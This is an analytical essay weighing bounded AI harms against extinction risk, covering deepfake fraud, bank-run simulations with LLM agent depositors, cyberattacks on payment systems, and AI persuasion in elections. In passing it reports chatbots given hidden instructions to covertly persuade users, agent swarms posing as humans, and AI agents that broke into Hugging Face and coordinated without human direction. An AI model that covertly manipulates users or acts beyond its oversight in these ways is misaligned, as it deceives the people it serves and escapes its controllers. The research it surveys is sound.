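The best-known AI fraud had a single victim, the British engineering firm Arup. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but then joined a video call with people who looked like the officer and other colleagues. Over a week he sent HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

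Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that Arup confirmed the use of fake voices and images. A senior Hong Kong police officer quoted by Tech Monitor believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos beforehand and used AI to add the voices.

The Arup case is a poor example of cheap mass fraud. With $25.6 million to gain, even a 1% chance of success would justify spending up to $256,000 on preparation, so high labour costs would not have protected the company. The fake colleagues probably raised the success rate instead, by overcoming the doubts of an employee who was already suspicious. The damage was also confined to Arup, which said that its financial stability and operations were unaffected and that nobody had broken into its systems.

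### What the crime figures can attribute to AI

In 2025, people reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, 26% more than in 2024. The centre also began counting complaints that mention AI that year. It received 22,364 of them, with reported losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
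| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to companies) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Impersonation of government officials | $798 million | $7 million | 1% |
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

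The shares are approximate, because the amounts that the FBI lists for each type of AI-related crime add up to only about $799 million. The FBI counts any complaint that mentions AI as AI-related, so the figures include victims who wrongly suspect a deepfake and miss those who never noticed one. The FBI believes many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. Even when a complaint correctly mentions AI, the fraud might have succeeded without it.

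The average loss in AI-related complaints to the FBI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. If most AI-related frauds were small, their average would be lower than the overall one, although people who lose $50 rarely report it.

The trend over time gives Carlini's argument little support so far. Reported losses more than doubled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Losses then took three years to double again. Phishing complaints fell by about a third between 2023 and 2025. Cryptocurrency has had a much clearer effect on the figures than AI has, featuring in complaints worth $11.4 billion in 2025. AI may still have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed, but nobody can tell without a comparable world that lacks AI.

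Most victims never report the crime to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the correction for unreported crime adds no evidence about AI's share. If the $148.2 billion estimate is right, online crime cost the United States more in 2025 than the Texas storm of 2021 did by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's estimate. Many victims never recover their savings, but the total loss is about 0.5% of output, and the economy absorbs it without a crisis.

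### How a rumour empties a bank

A bank lends out most of the money that its depositors may withdraw at any time. A bank with $100 million in deposits, $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans and bonds, for example, owns $5 million more than it owes. If depositors withdraw $30 million in a day, the bank can pay the first $10 million from its cash but has to sell assets to raise the other $20 million. If buyers pay only 80 cents on the dollar in a hurried sale, it must sell $25 million of assets to raise that amount. The $5 million loss uses up its entire surplus, and further withdrawals would leave it owing more than it owns.

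A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because anyone who expects other depositors to run does best to run first, even if the bank is sound. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this logic in 1983, and phones have since made runs much faster. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, cite payments data showing run-like withdrawals at 22 American banks that month. A few large depositors drove these withdrawals, mostly at banks with weak finances. Social media appears to have sped up the run on Silicon Valley Bank, but the bank had also lost heavily on its bonds.

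AI lowers the cost of producing a rumour and making it look like news. The British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed 500 UK residents AI-made false stories about banks. Tech Monitor reports that a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% said they were somewhat likely to. The researchers calculated that £10 of advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits.

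That estimate is probably far too high. It relies on what people said they would do, and someone scrolling past an advert pays less attention than someone answering a survey about it. The participants were also ordinary savers, whose deposits are mostly insured, whereas large uninsured depositors did the damage in 2023.

Rajan and Ruaño simulated bank runs in which a language model played the depositors. Runs were more likely and faster when depositors had more contact with one another, even though the bank's finances were the same. Failures began to spread sharply between banks once the rate at which information spilled over between them reached about 0.10. The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept, not a forecast. It suggests that a convincing rumour would do most harm where several banks share a circle of customers, as Silicon Valley Bank and its neighbours did.

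AI agents could also join a bank run directly if savers let them manage their accounts. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, gave deposits in a simulated bank to fifteen copies of the same model. The bank would survive if they left their money alone. In each of twelve rounds, every agent chose a probability of withdrawing, knowing only its own position and the bank's public finances from the previous round. The bank failed in 77% of simulations, and it failed every time with four of the seven models tested.

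When the agents could form coalitions whose members committed to staying, the failure rate dropped to 26%. Commitments worked best early, before withdrawals prompted more withdrawals. Averaged over three kinds of financial experiment, offers to pay agents for staying attracted only about half as much early participation as unpaid coalitions did. Fu and colleagues deliberately made failure possible and gave the bank no deposit insurer or central bank, so the 77% figure is not an estimate of how often a real bank would fail. The experiment does show that capable agents, each protecting its own money, can cause a bank to fail even when none of them wants to harm it.

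### When payments stop

Banks settle what they owe each other through a few central payment systems, and each bank relies on incoming payments to fund its outgoing ones. If a system stops, a bank that cannot receive money holds back its own payments, which leaves other banks short. Companies cannot pay wages or suppliers. Traders miss deadlines for posting collateral, the assets that guarantee their debts, and their lenders may start selling those assets. Banks can catch up by evening after a delay of a few hours. After several days, firms with little cash would start to default even if customers owed them plenty.

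*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), cites two recent outages. A technical fault halted the Bank of England's settlement system for several hours in August 2023, and another stopped the euro area's system, TARGET, for much of a day in February 2025. Neither outage was an attack or brought down a bank, and a long outage in a large economy has no recent precedent.

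The IMF researchers worry more about the scale of cyberattacks than about new kinds of attack. Banks use the same operating systems, cloud companies and open-source software, so an AI that finds a flaw in one of these can quickly expose many banks. Staff also have less time to react. CrowdStrike, which sells defences against such attacks, found that intruders now take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they enter to another, 65% less than a year earlier.

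The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes how losses from a cyberattack could spread from one bank to others. Very large losses make the bank's lenders doubt that it can repay them, so they withdraw funding. The bank then has to sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices and reduces the value of similar assets at other banks.

In May the IMF said two things still limited this risk. Few people had access to the most capable models, and closed, specialised banking software is harder for attackers to study than open-source code. The IMF expected both protections to erode quickly. Limited access already looks like a weaker protection since GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range.

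Regulators have also become more worried. In July the Bank of England saw a significant increase in cyber and operational risks to financial stability, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions. At the end of August the FSB (2026) published a letter in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI. According to the FSB's summary, Bailey warned that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks enough to undermine confidence across whole markets. These warnings show where regulators think the danger lies, but they offer little basis for estimating its probability.

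Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated in 2023 that a cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, in a scenario developed with researchers in Cambridge. That would be about 3% of one year's world output, a very large but bounded catastrophe. Insurers at Lloyd's sell cover against cyberattacks, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

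### Many firms relying on one model

A shared AI model can cause losses at many lenders at once without any attacker. Suppose ten lenders each have a 5% chance, in any year, of badly misjudging the risk of one kind of loan. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same model and make no checks of their own, it is 5%. The average number of lenders in trouble is the same in both cases, but sharing the model concentrates the losses in rare years when all the lenders are in trouble and cannot help each other. Real lenders fall between these extremes.

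The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) describes this danger for credit and a similar one for trading. Tobias Adrian explains in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) that some AI-based funds already adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones. If many systems react to the same news by selling at once, the price drops. The drop breaches other funds' risk limits, and their lenders demand more collateral, which forces further sales. Adrian expects future flash crashes, sudden price falls that often reverse quickly, to come less from coding errors and more from such parallel reactions.

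Flash crashes can happen without modern AI. In May 2010, ordinary trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down about 9% on the day, and it recovered much of the loss within half an hour. It is still unclear what risk language models would add. The Bank of England is running simulations to find out whether AI agents copy each other and amplify sales in a stressed market (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). A group of industry experts advising the Bank is studying how automation and shared technology could speed up contagion (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

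Firms that rely on the same AI supplier can also lose service at the same time. A similar failure happened in July 2024, when a faulty software update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. The FSB (2025) advises authorities to look at how essential each AI service is, how few companies provide it and how hard it would be to replace. Regulators could make concentration worse by approving only a few AI suppliers, which Adrian advises against. Adrian also thinks well-governed AI could make decisions more varied than they are now.

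### What limits the damage

Delaying a payment gives someone time to notice that it is fraudulent. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases and saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. In one case, a city government in Oregon had sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had already frozen that account because of an earlier case, so the sender's bank could recall the money. Freezing works well when victims act fast, but the amount saved was only about 3% of all losses reported that year. Cryptocurrency transfers are especially hard to recover, because no intermediary bank can reverse them. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours.

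Delays have also stopped very large thefts. In 2016 hackers tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank through its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Questions about the orders held up most of the transfers, but the thieves got away with $81 million.

Transaction limits reduce the average take. If a limit cut it from $2,000 to $500 in the earlier example, a fraudster who spent $1 per target would still earn $9 per target. The take would have to fall below $50 to make the fraud unprofitable, and a limit that low would make the account useless for rent or a car repair. Limits therefore protect a victim's savings better than they deter the fraudster. Governments also use them to slow bank runs. Greece restricted cash withdrawals to €60 a day in 2015, which kept its banks from failing but made ordinary business harder.

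Deposit insurance removes insured depositors' reason to run. The United States insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and Rajan and Ruaño found much higher withdrawal rates among uninsured depositors in their simulations. At Silicon Valley Bank, more than 90% of deposits were above the limit, so insurance could not stop the run. The government then guaranteed all the bank's deposits to keep the panic from spreading. Deposit insurance does not reimburse customers who send money to fraudsters, and it cannot give people access to their accounts during an outage.

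Central bank lending can help banks avoid forced sales. The imaginary bank that had to raise $20 million could borrow it from the central bank, with its loans and bonds as collateral, and avoid the $5 million loss. In March 2023 the Federal Reserve went further and lent against bonds at their face value, although their market price was lower. But a bank has to arrange its collateral before it can borrow. Silicon Valley Bank had not arranged enough, and a run that lasts a day leaves almost no time to do so.

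Central banks have limited power to help after a cyberattack, because loans cannot repair computers. Adrian and colleagues recommend dividing networks into sections, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest, and practising recovery in advance. In his letter, Bailey asks for the same readiness from the technology companies that banks depend on. Banks also need copies of their records that an intruder cannot alter, because a bank that does not know what each customer owns cannot safely reopen, no matter how much cash it can borrow.

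## Election interference

Election interference is a covert or illegal attempt to change who wins an election or to make people reject the result. Attackers can target voter registers and counting computers, much as they would target a bank or a power company, but most fears about AI concern deceiving voters. To win votes by deception, an attacker has to make convincing material, get people to see it, and change first their views and then their votes. Discrediting a result takes fewer steps, because people can distrust a count without changing how they vote.

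AI has made material for election interference very cheap to produce, and in written conversations AI now persuades people better than skilled humans do. Getting voters' attention is still hard, and most experiments measure people's stated opinions rather than their votes.

### Making the material

In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people, many of whom posed as Americans online. A language model can now do most of their writing. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped shortly before the vote. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them.

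Commercial chatbots offer only partial protection. Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. They consistently disputed conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

Lies about elections were already easy to produce, since anyone can put a false caption on an old photograph, so it matters less that AI makes them easier. AI helps most with work that used to take skill, such as faking a politician's voice or writing fluently in a language that the attacker doesn't speak.

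### Getting it seen

Most propaganda reaches few of the people it could persuade. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that just 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's content in 2016, and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI can run more accounts and test more versions of a post, but every post still competes with everything else in a person's feed.

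Persuading voters with chatbots is even harder, because voters have to agree to talk to them. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to try it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, only 73 sent the bot at least two messages.

A company could avoid this problem by secretly changing a chatbot that people already use. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. A subtler attempt would be limited to suitable conversations, which are rare. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about one in 10,000 the user asked for a voting recommendation.

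### Changing a view

AI is very persuasive once someone starts talking to it. The largest experiment is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most advanced models moved people by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

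In these experiments, tailoring arguments with personal information never added more than one point of persuasion, although many people fear that AI will sway voters by targeting each person's psychology. Prompting models to pack the conversation with facts worked better, making them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. The facts were often wrong, however, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Training a small open model, of a size that can run on a laptop, to choose its most persuasive replies raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, comparable to an older version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

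Newer models also outperform human experts at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a human. AI's advantage may therefore be smaller on social media, where posts are short and few people read 300-word replies.

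These experiments paid people to talk politics with a persuasive AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then secretly instructed some copies to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, but only when the subject fitted naturally. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week on any topic.

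After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open attempt at persuasion shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the shifts would have been roughly 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the secret group never encountered an argument about basic income, although the researchers had added features to bring the topic up more often.

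Rarity was only part of the reason, because people whose earlier habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many arguments but changed their minds no more than others. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is probably too weak to persuade people as a long discussion does. Users in the secret group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a model to persuade, which might work better than the cautious instruction they gave theirs.

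### From views to votes

Views about candidates in a well-known contest are harder to change than views about basic income. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Candidate preferences moved by two to three points on a 100-point scale. When asked how they would vote that day, participants were 2.1 points more likely to choose Harris after the pro-Harris conversation and 1.4 points more likely to choose Trump after the pro-Trump one.

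The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the team repeated the experiment with about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American. Perhaps Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Harris and Trump. In Canada, conversations that used facts and evidence raised intended votes for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, by 7.2 points, compared with 2.5 points when the model had to avoid facts.

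Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that about a third of the American effect on candidate preference remained a month later. It puts the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote, so even a third of the original shift might match the effect of a good campaign. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). They also heard from only one side, while real voters hear from the other side, friends and the news as well.

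Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act may also take different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised signatures on real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. The models and strategies that changed opinions most weren't reliably the ones that produced the most signatures. An evaluation that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model that is good at getting people to vote or keeping them home. But voting can take an afternoon, far longer than the few seconds it takes to sign an online petition, so the petition results may not apply to voting.

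### Coordinated AI personas

In a *Science* article from early 2026, Schroeder and colleagues worry about "malicious AI swarms", large groups of AI agents that pose as ordinary people. The agents keep the same identities over time and remember past conversations. They pursue a common goal in different voices, adapt to how people respond, and work across several platforms with little human supervision. Older botnets are easier to detect because they mostly repeat the same message.

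Fake audio and video already appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated without human direction, but they didn't need to pass as human.

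Claims about the political effects are mostly predictions. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to make an opinion falsely appear to be the majority view, which people often adopt. They also expect swarms to test millions of small variations of a message, and to harass journalists and politicians until some withdraw from public life. They say that whether this happens depends partly on how platforms respond. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the danger in Africa, reports that the components are already emerging but finds no proof that anyone has widely deployed fully autonomous swarms.

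No experiment has yet measured a swarm's effect on an election. The laboratory results can't show what that effect would be, because they come from nine-minute conversations, which don't test the apparent popularity and repetition a swarm would rely on. Harassment may be the most credible of the predictions, since it needs only one target and no change in public opinion.

### How many people an attacker would have to reach

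Suppose that 5 million people vote and one candidate leads by 1%, or 50,000 votes. Every voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 25,000 switches would erase the lead. The number of switched votes depends on three things:

votes switched = voters reached × share who switch × share who stay switched until election day

If 2% of those reached switch and stay switched, the attacker has to reach 1.25 million people, a quarter of all voters. The 2% is close to what Lin and colleagues found in the United States, but they measured the effect immediately after the conversation. If only a third of the effect lasted, the attacker would need to reach 3.75 million people. Persuading people to vote who would have stayed at home is less efficient than switching votes, because each of them changes the margin by one vote instead of two.

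The table applies the experimental results to this imaginary election.

| Method | Voters reached | Share who switch and stay switched | Votes switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political conversations with a quarter of voters | 1.25 million | 2% | 25,000 |
| The same, if two thirds of the effect fades | 1.25 million | 0.67% | About 8,300 |
| An advert inviting every voter to chat with a bot | 44,000 | 2% | About 900 |
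| Hidden instructions in a chatbot that half of voters use | 2.5 million | 1% | 25,000 |

A determined attacker could afford 1.25 million conversations, which would cost around $4.6 million at the roughly $3.70 each that Chen and colleagues paid. But at their response rate, about 140 million people would have to see the advert, 28 times as many as vote in this election.

Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote won, against $100 for conventional video adverts. That comparison is weak because they assumed that adverts would keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, while chatbots would keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. The median was 14%, which would cut the cost of adverts to about $7 per vote. However, their chatbots ran on older models that did no better than campaign adverts in the survey, and *Benchmarking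 Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models do better.

Hidden instructions are the most worrying method in the table, because the company already has the audience. The 1% comes from Velez and colleagues, and the true figure could easily be zero, since their margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. They chose a topic on which few people have firm views, and they expect a smaller effect in a prominent election. The company would also risk discovery, since outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and compare the answers. Still, a few companies serve so many people that even a very small effect could decide a close race.

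Some real elections are decided by much less than 1% of the vote. In Georgia in 2020, about 5 million people voted for president and Joe Biden won by 11,779 votes. Fewer than 6,000 Biden voters switching to Donald Trump would have reversed that result. If 2% of the people reached switched, an attacker would have had to reach about 295,000 of them. But an attacker can't know months ahead which state will be that close, and Biden would have won the presidency without Georgia. Rival campaigns can also use the same tools, and their effects would partly cancel out.

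### Romania's annulled election

Romania held the first round of a presidential election on 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent with single-digit support in most polls, came first with 23%. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. Romania's president had already declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. It involved about 25,000 accounts, most of which had become very active only two weeks before the vote, and payments to influencers who did not disclose them. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The documents suggested Russian involvement but contained little direct proof.

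AI's role is unclear. The court mentioned the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI among its reasons, but the published documents mostly describe paid influencers, coordinated accounts and the way TikTok recommends videos. People could have run the whole campaign without a language model. Part of it may have been domestic. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had found that money from a rival party, the National Liberals, funded one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu.

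Nobody knows how many votes the campaign won either. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, who missed the runoff. If the campaign persuaded 2% of the people it reached, it would have had to reach 17.5 million people to win that many votes, nearly every registered voter in the country. He probably had a lot of real support, and the videos may have persuaded far more than 2% of the people they reached, because many Romanians were hearing of him for the first time. Experiments on famous candidates like Trump and Harris provide little evidence about how fast an unknown candidate can rise.

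A small operation could have mattered in the same vote. Second place led to the runoff, and only 2,740 votes separated it from third. A campaign that won the votes of 2% of the people it reached would have needed to reach about 137,000 people to gain that many.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Elsewhere in 2024, the predicted flood of AI deception had little visible effect on elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election and 11 during the French and European ones, and found no evidence that any of them changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and judged that half had no deceptive intent. Much of the deceptive content would have been easy to make without AI. Narayanan also criticized the 2023 extinction statement, so a person can reject the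 extinction framing and also doubt that AI poses much danger to elections.

Such reviews can rule out a large, obvious effect, but they could not distinguish a shift of half a percentage point from the many other influences on a result. They also cover only the models of 2024.

American campaigns used far more AI in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 than in the 2024 cycle. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-made adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in making American elections look bad, but *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) also reports more than 200. One advert showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic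 candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Many of the adverts did not disclose their use of AI, and federal law does not regulate its use in politics.

These were mostly attacks by one American campaign on another, paid for like any other advert. Democrats won control of Congress, but it is not yet known whether the adverts moved votes, and *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still lists AI's effectiveness among the open questions. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups favouring rapid AI development spent heavily but struggled to win races, so even well-funded persuasion can fail when voters dislike the cause. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) expects the data that AI companies gathered in this campaign to help aim future adverts at very narrow audiences. The British experiments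 suggest that such targeting will add less than the advertisers hope.

Voters also consult AI on their own. One in five planned to use it to research a race, according to a consultants' survey that Xinhua cites, and advisers now coach candidates on how to influence chatbots' answers about them. For now this is a small part of AI use. About 0.7% of conversations on the experimental chatbot that Velez and colleagues ran through the summer concerned the midterms.

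### Trust in the result

An attacker who wants people to reject an election result doesn't need to change any votes. In September, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported experts' concern that voters would doubt real recordings as well as believe fake ones. A politician caught on tape can then claim the recording is fake. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some attackers may welcome being caught, because news that swarms are active makes every online opinion look suspect.

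Powerful people can do the same damage without AI. After losing the 2020 election, Donald Trump claimed fraud, and dozens of courts rejected the lawsuits that followed. Georgia recounted its 5 million paper ballots by hand and confirmed the result, but for years afterward polls found that most Republicans still did not think Biden had won legitimately.

In July 2026 Trump warned in a televised address that foreign countries could attack American elections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* found that he gave no evidence of disrupted elections in the speech, and that his administration had reduced its own efforts against foreign disinformation. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies.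 This makes a convincing fake on election day, such as a video of officials destroying ballots, more dangerous, because someone voters trust has to refute it within hours.

### When the harm can be undone

Courts can undo a bad election by ordering a rerun, if they act in time. Romania voted again in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing, and Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, defeated another nationalist in the runoff with 54%. The country got an elected president about five months late. Austria's constitutional court annulled a presidential runoff in 2016 because officials had broken the counting rules, and the same candidate won the rerun by a wider margin. In Malawi, judges annulled the 2019 presidential election over altered tally sheets, and the challenger won the rerun.

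Rerunning an election is a poor remedy when the interference worked by persuading voters. A court can examine an altered tally sheet, but nobody can identify the 25,000 voters who changed their minds because of a lie, or show that they would otherwise have voted differently. Annulling an election also discards the votes of people the interference never reached. Many Romanians saw the court's decision as itself an attack on democracy, and a government that fears losing could cancel an honest election by claiming that interference had misled voters.

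If no court intervenes, the next election usually limits the loss to one term. During that term, the winner may still start a war, appoint judges for life or cut a programme on which people's lives depend. These losses can be very large without being permanent, so a stolen election is normally a bounded catastrophe at worst.

The harm is much harder to reverse when the winner uses their term to make losing the next election unlikely. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party did this without AI or a stolen election. It won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, rewrote the constitution and the election rules, and then won the next three elections. Interference would matter most where a small majority gives the winner control of the courts, the election authority and the broadcasters, and least where other institutions can refuse an illegal order.

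Schroeder and colleagues describe another route, in which years of coordinated doubt about courts and election officials make people accept "emergency" measures such as postponing an election or rejecting a certified result. They present this as an extreme case, and no country has yet lost its elections this way because of AI. Such a loss would still be bounded if the country's people could eventually recover their power to choose their government. It would count as existential only if it were permanent and on a much larger scale.

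## How the expected losses compare

Suppose AI creates a 10% chance, over the next decade, of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. Its expected loss, the probability multiplied by the loss, is 100 deaths. Human extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. Extinction would have the same expected loss if its probability over the decade were 100 divided by 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 80 million.

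A death count leaves out most of the harm from a blackout or a large fraud, so a fairer comparison also includes financial damage. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, based on what people pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would give up $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, a disaster that killed 1,000 people and did $100 billion of damage would cost $110 billion, and a 10% chance of it would have an expected loss of $11 billion. Extinction would cost $82 quadrillion at the same value per life, so its expected loss would also be $11 billion if its probability were about 1 in 7 million.

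The value of a life is the least certain number in this comparison. $82 quadrillion is about 750 times the world's annual output, so nobody could pay it. People in poor countries can also afford to pay far less than Americans for the same safety. But a lower value does not change the ranking much. At $1 million per life, the break-even chance is about 1 in 800,000.

The table repeats the calculation for larger disasters, each with a 10% chance of happening within the decade.

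| Disaster | Expected loss | Chance of extinction with the same expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 100 deaths | About 1 in 80 million |
| 1,000 deaths and $100 billion of damage | $11 billion | About 1 in 7 million |
| An attack on a major payments system that costs $3.5 trillion, as in the Lloyd's scenario | $350 billion | About 1 in 230,000 |
| A pandemic that kills 50 million people | 5 million deaths | About 1 in 1,600 |
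| Any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity | 82 million deaths | 1 in 100 |

The last two disasters are also bounded catastrophes if society recovers from them. Extinction easily outweighs the critics' usual examples, but not necessarily every disaster short of extinction.

Bounded disasters can recur, unlike extinction, but this strengthens the critics' case only a little. Ten disasters like the first one would raise the break-even chance of extinction tenfold, to 1 in 8 million. Steady losses can add up to more than a rare shock. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025. A decade of losses at that rate would equal the expected loss from a 1 in 55,000 chance of extinction.

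Election interference is harder to include because honest government has no market price. If extinction had a 0.1% chance over the decade, a 10% chance of a stolen election would have the same expected loss only if the stolen election were as bad as 82 million deaths. It might be that bad if it started a major war, but not if it led only to an ordinary lost term in office.

These figures count only people alive today, and the loss from extinction would be far larger still if they included the people who would never be born. Even without future generations, critics who want bounded harms to come first can't justify that priority by the size of the loss. They need to show that the probabilities are untrustworthy, that expected loss is the wrong guide, or that money spent on bounded harms achieves more.

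### Heavy tails and the size of blackouts

So far each disaster has had a single size. Real ones vary, and in a heavy-tailed distribution rare, very large events make up a large share of the total loss. The simplest example is a power law:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^α

L is the loss from one event, m is the smallest loss, and x is any loss of at least m. A lower exponent α makes large losses more common. If α is above 1, the expected loss from one event is αm/(α − 1), and events with losses above x contribute a share of (m/x)^(α − 1) to it.

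At α = 1.2, only 1 in 4,000 events exceeds 1,000 times the minimum loss, but these events account for 25% of the expected loss. The average loss is six times the minimum, although half of all events are smaller than 1.8 times the minimum. Someone who had seen a few dozen events would probably have seen none this large, and would underestimate the average.

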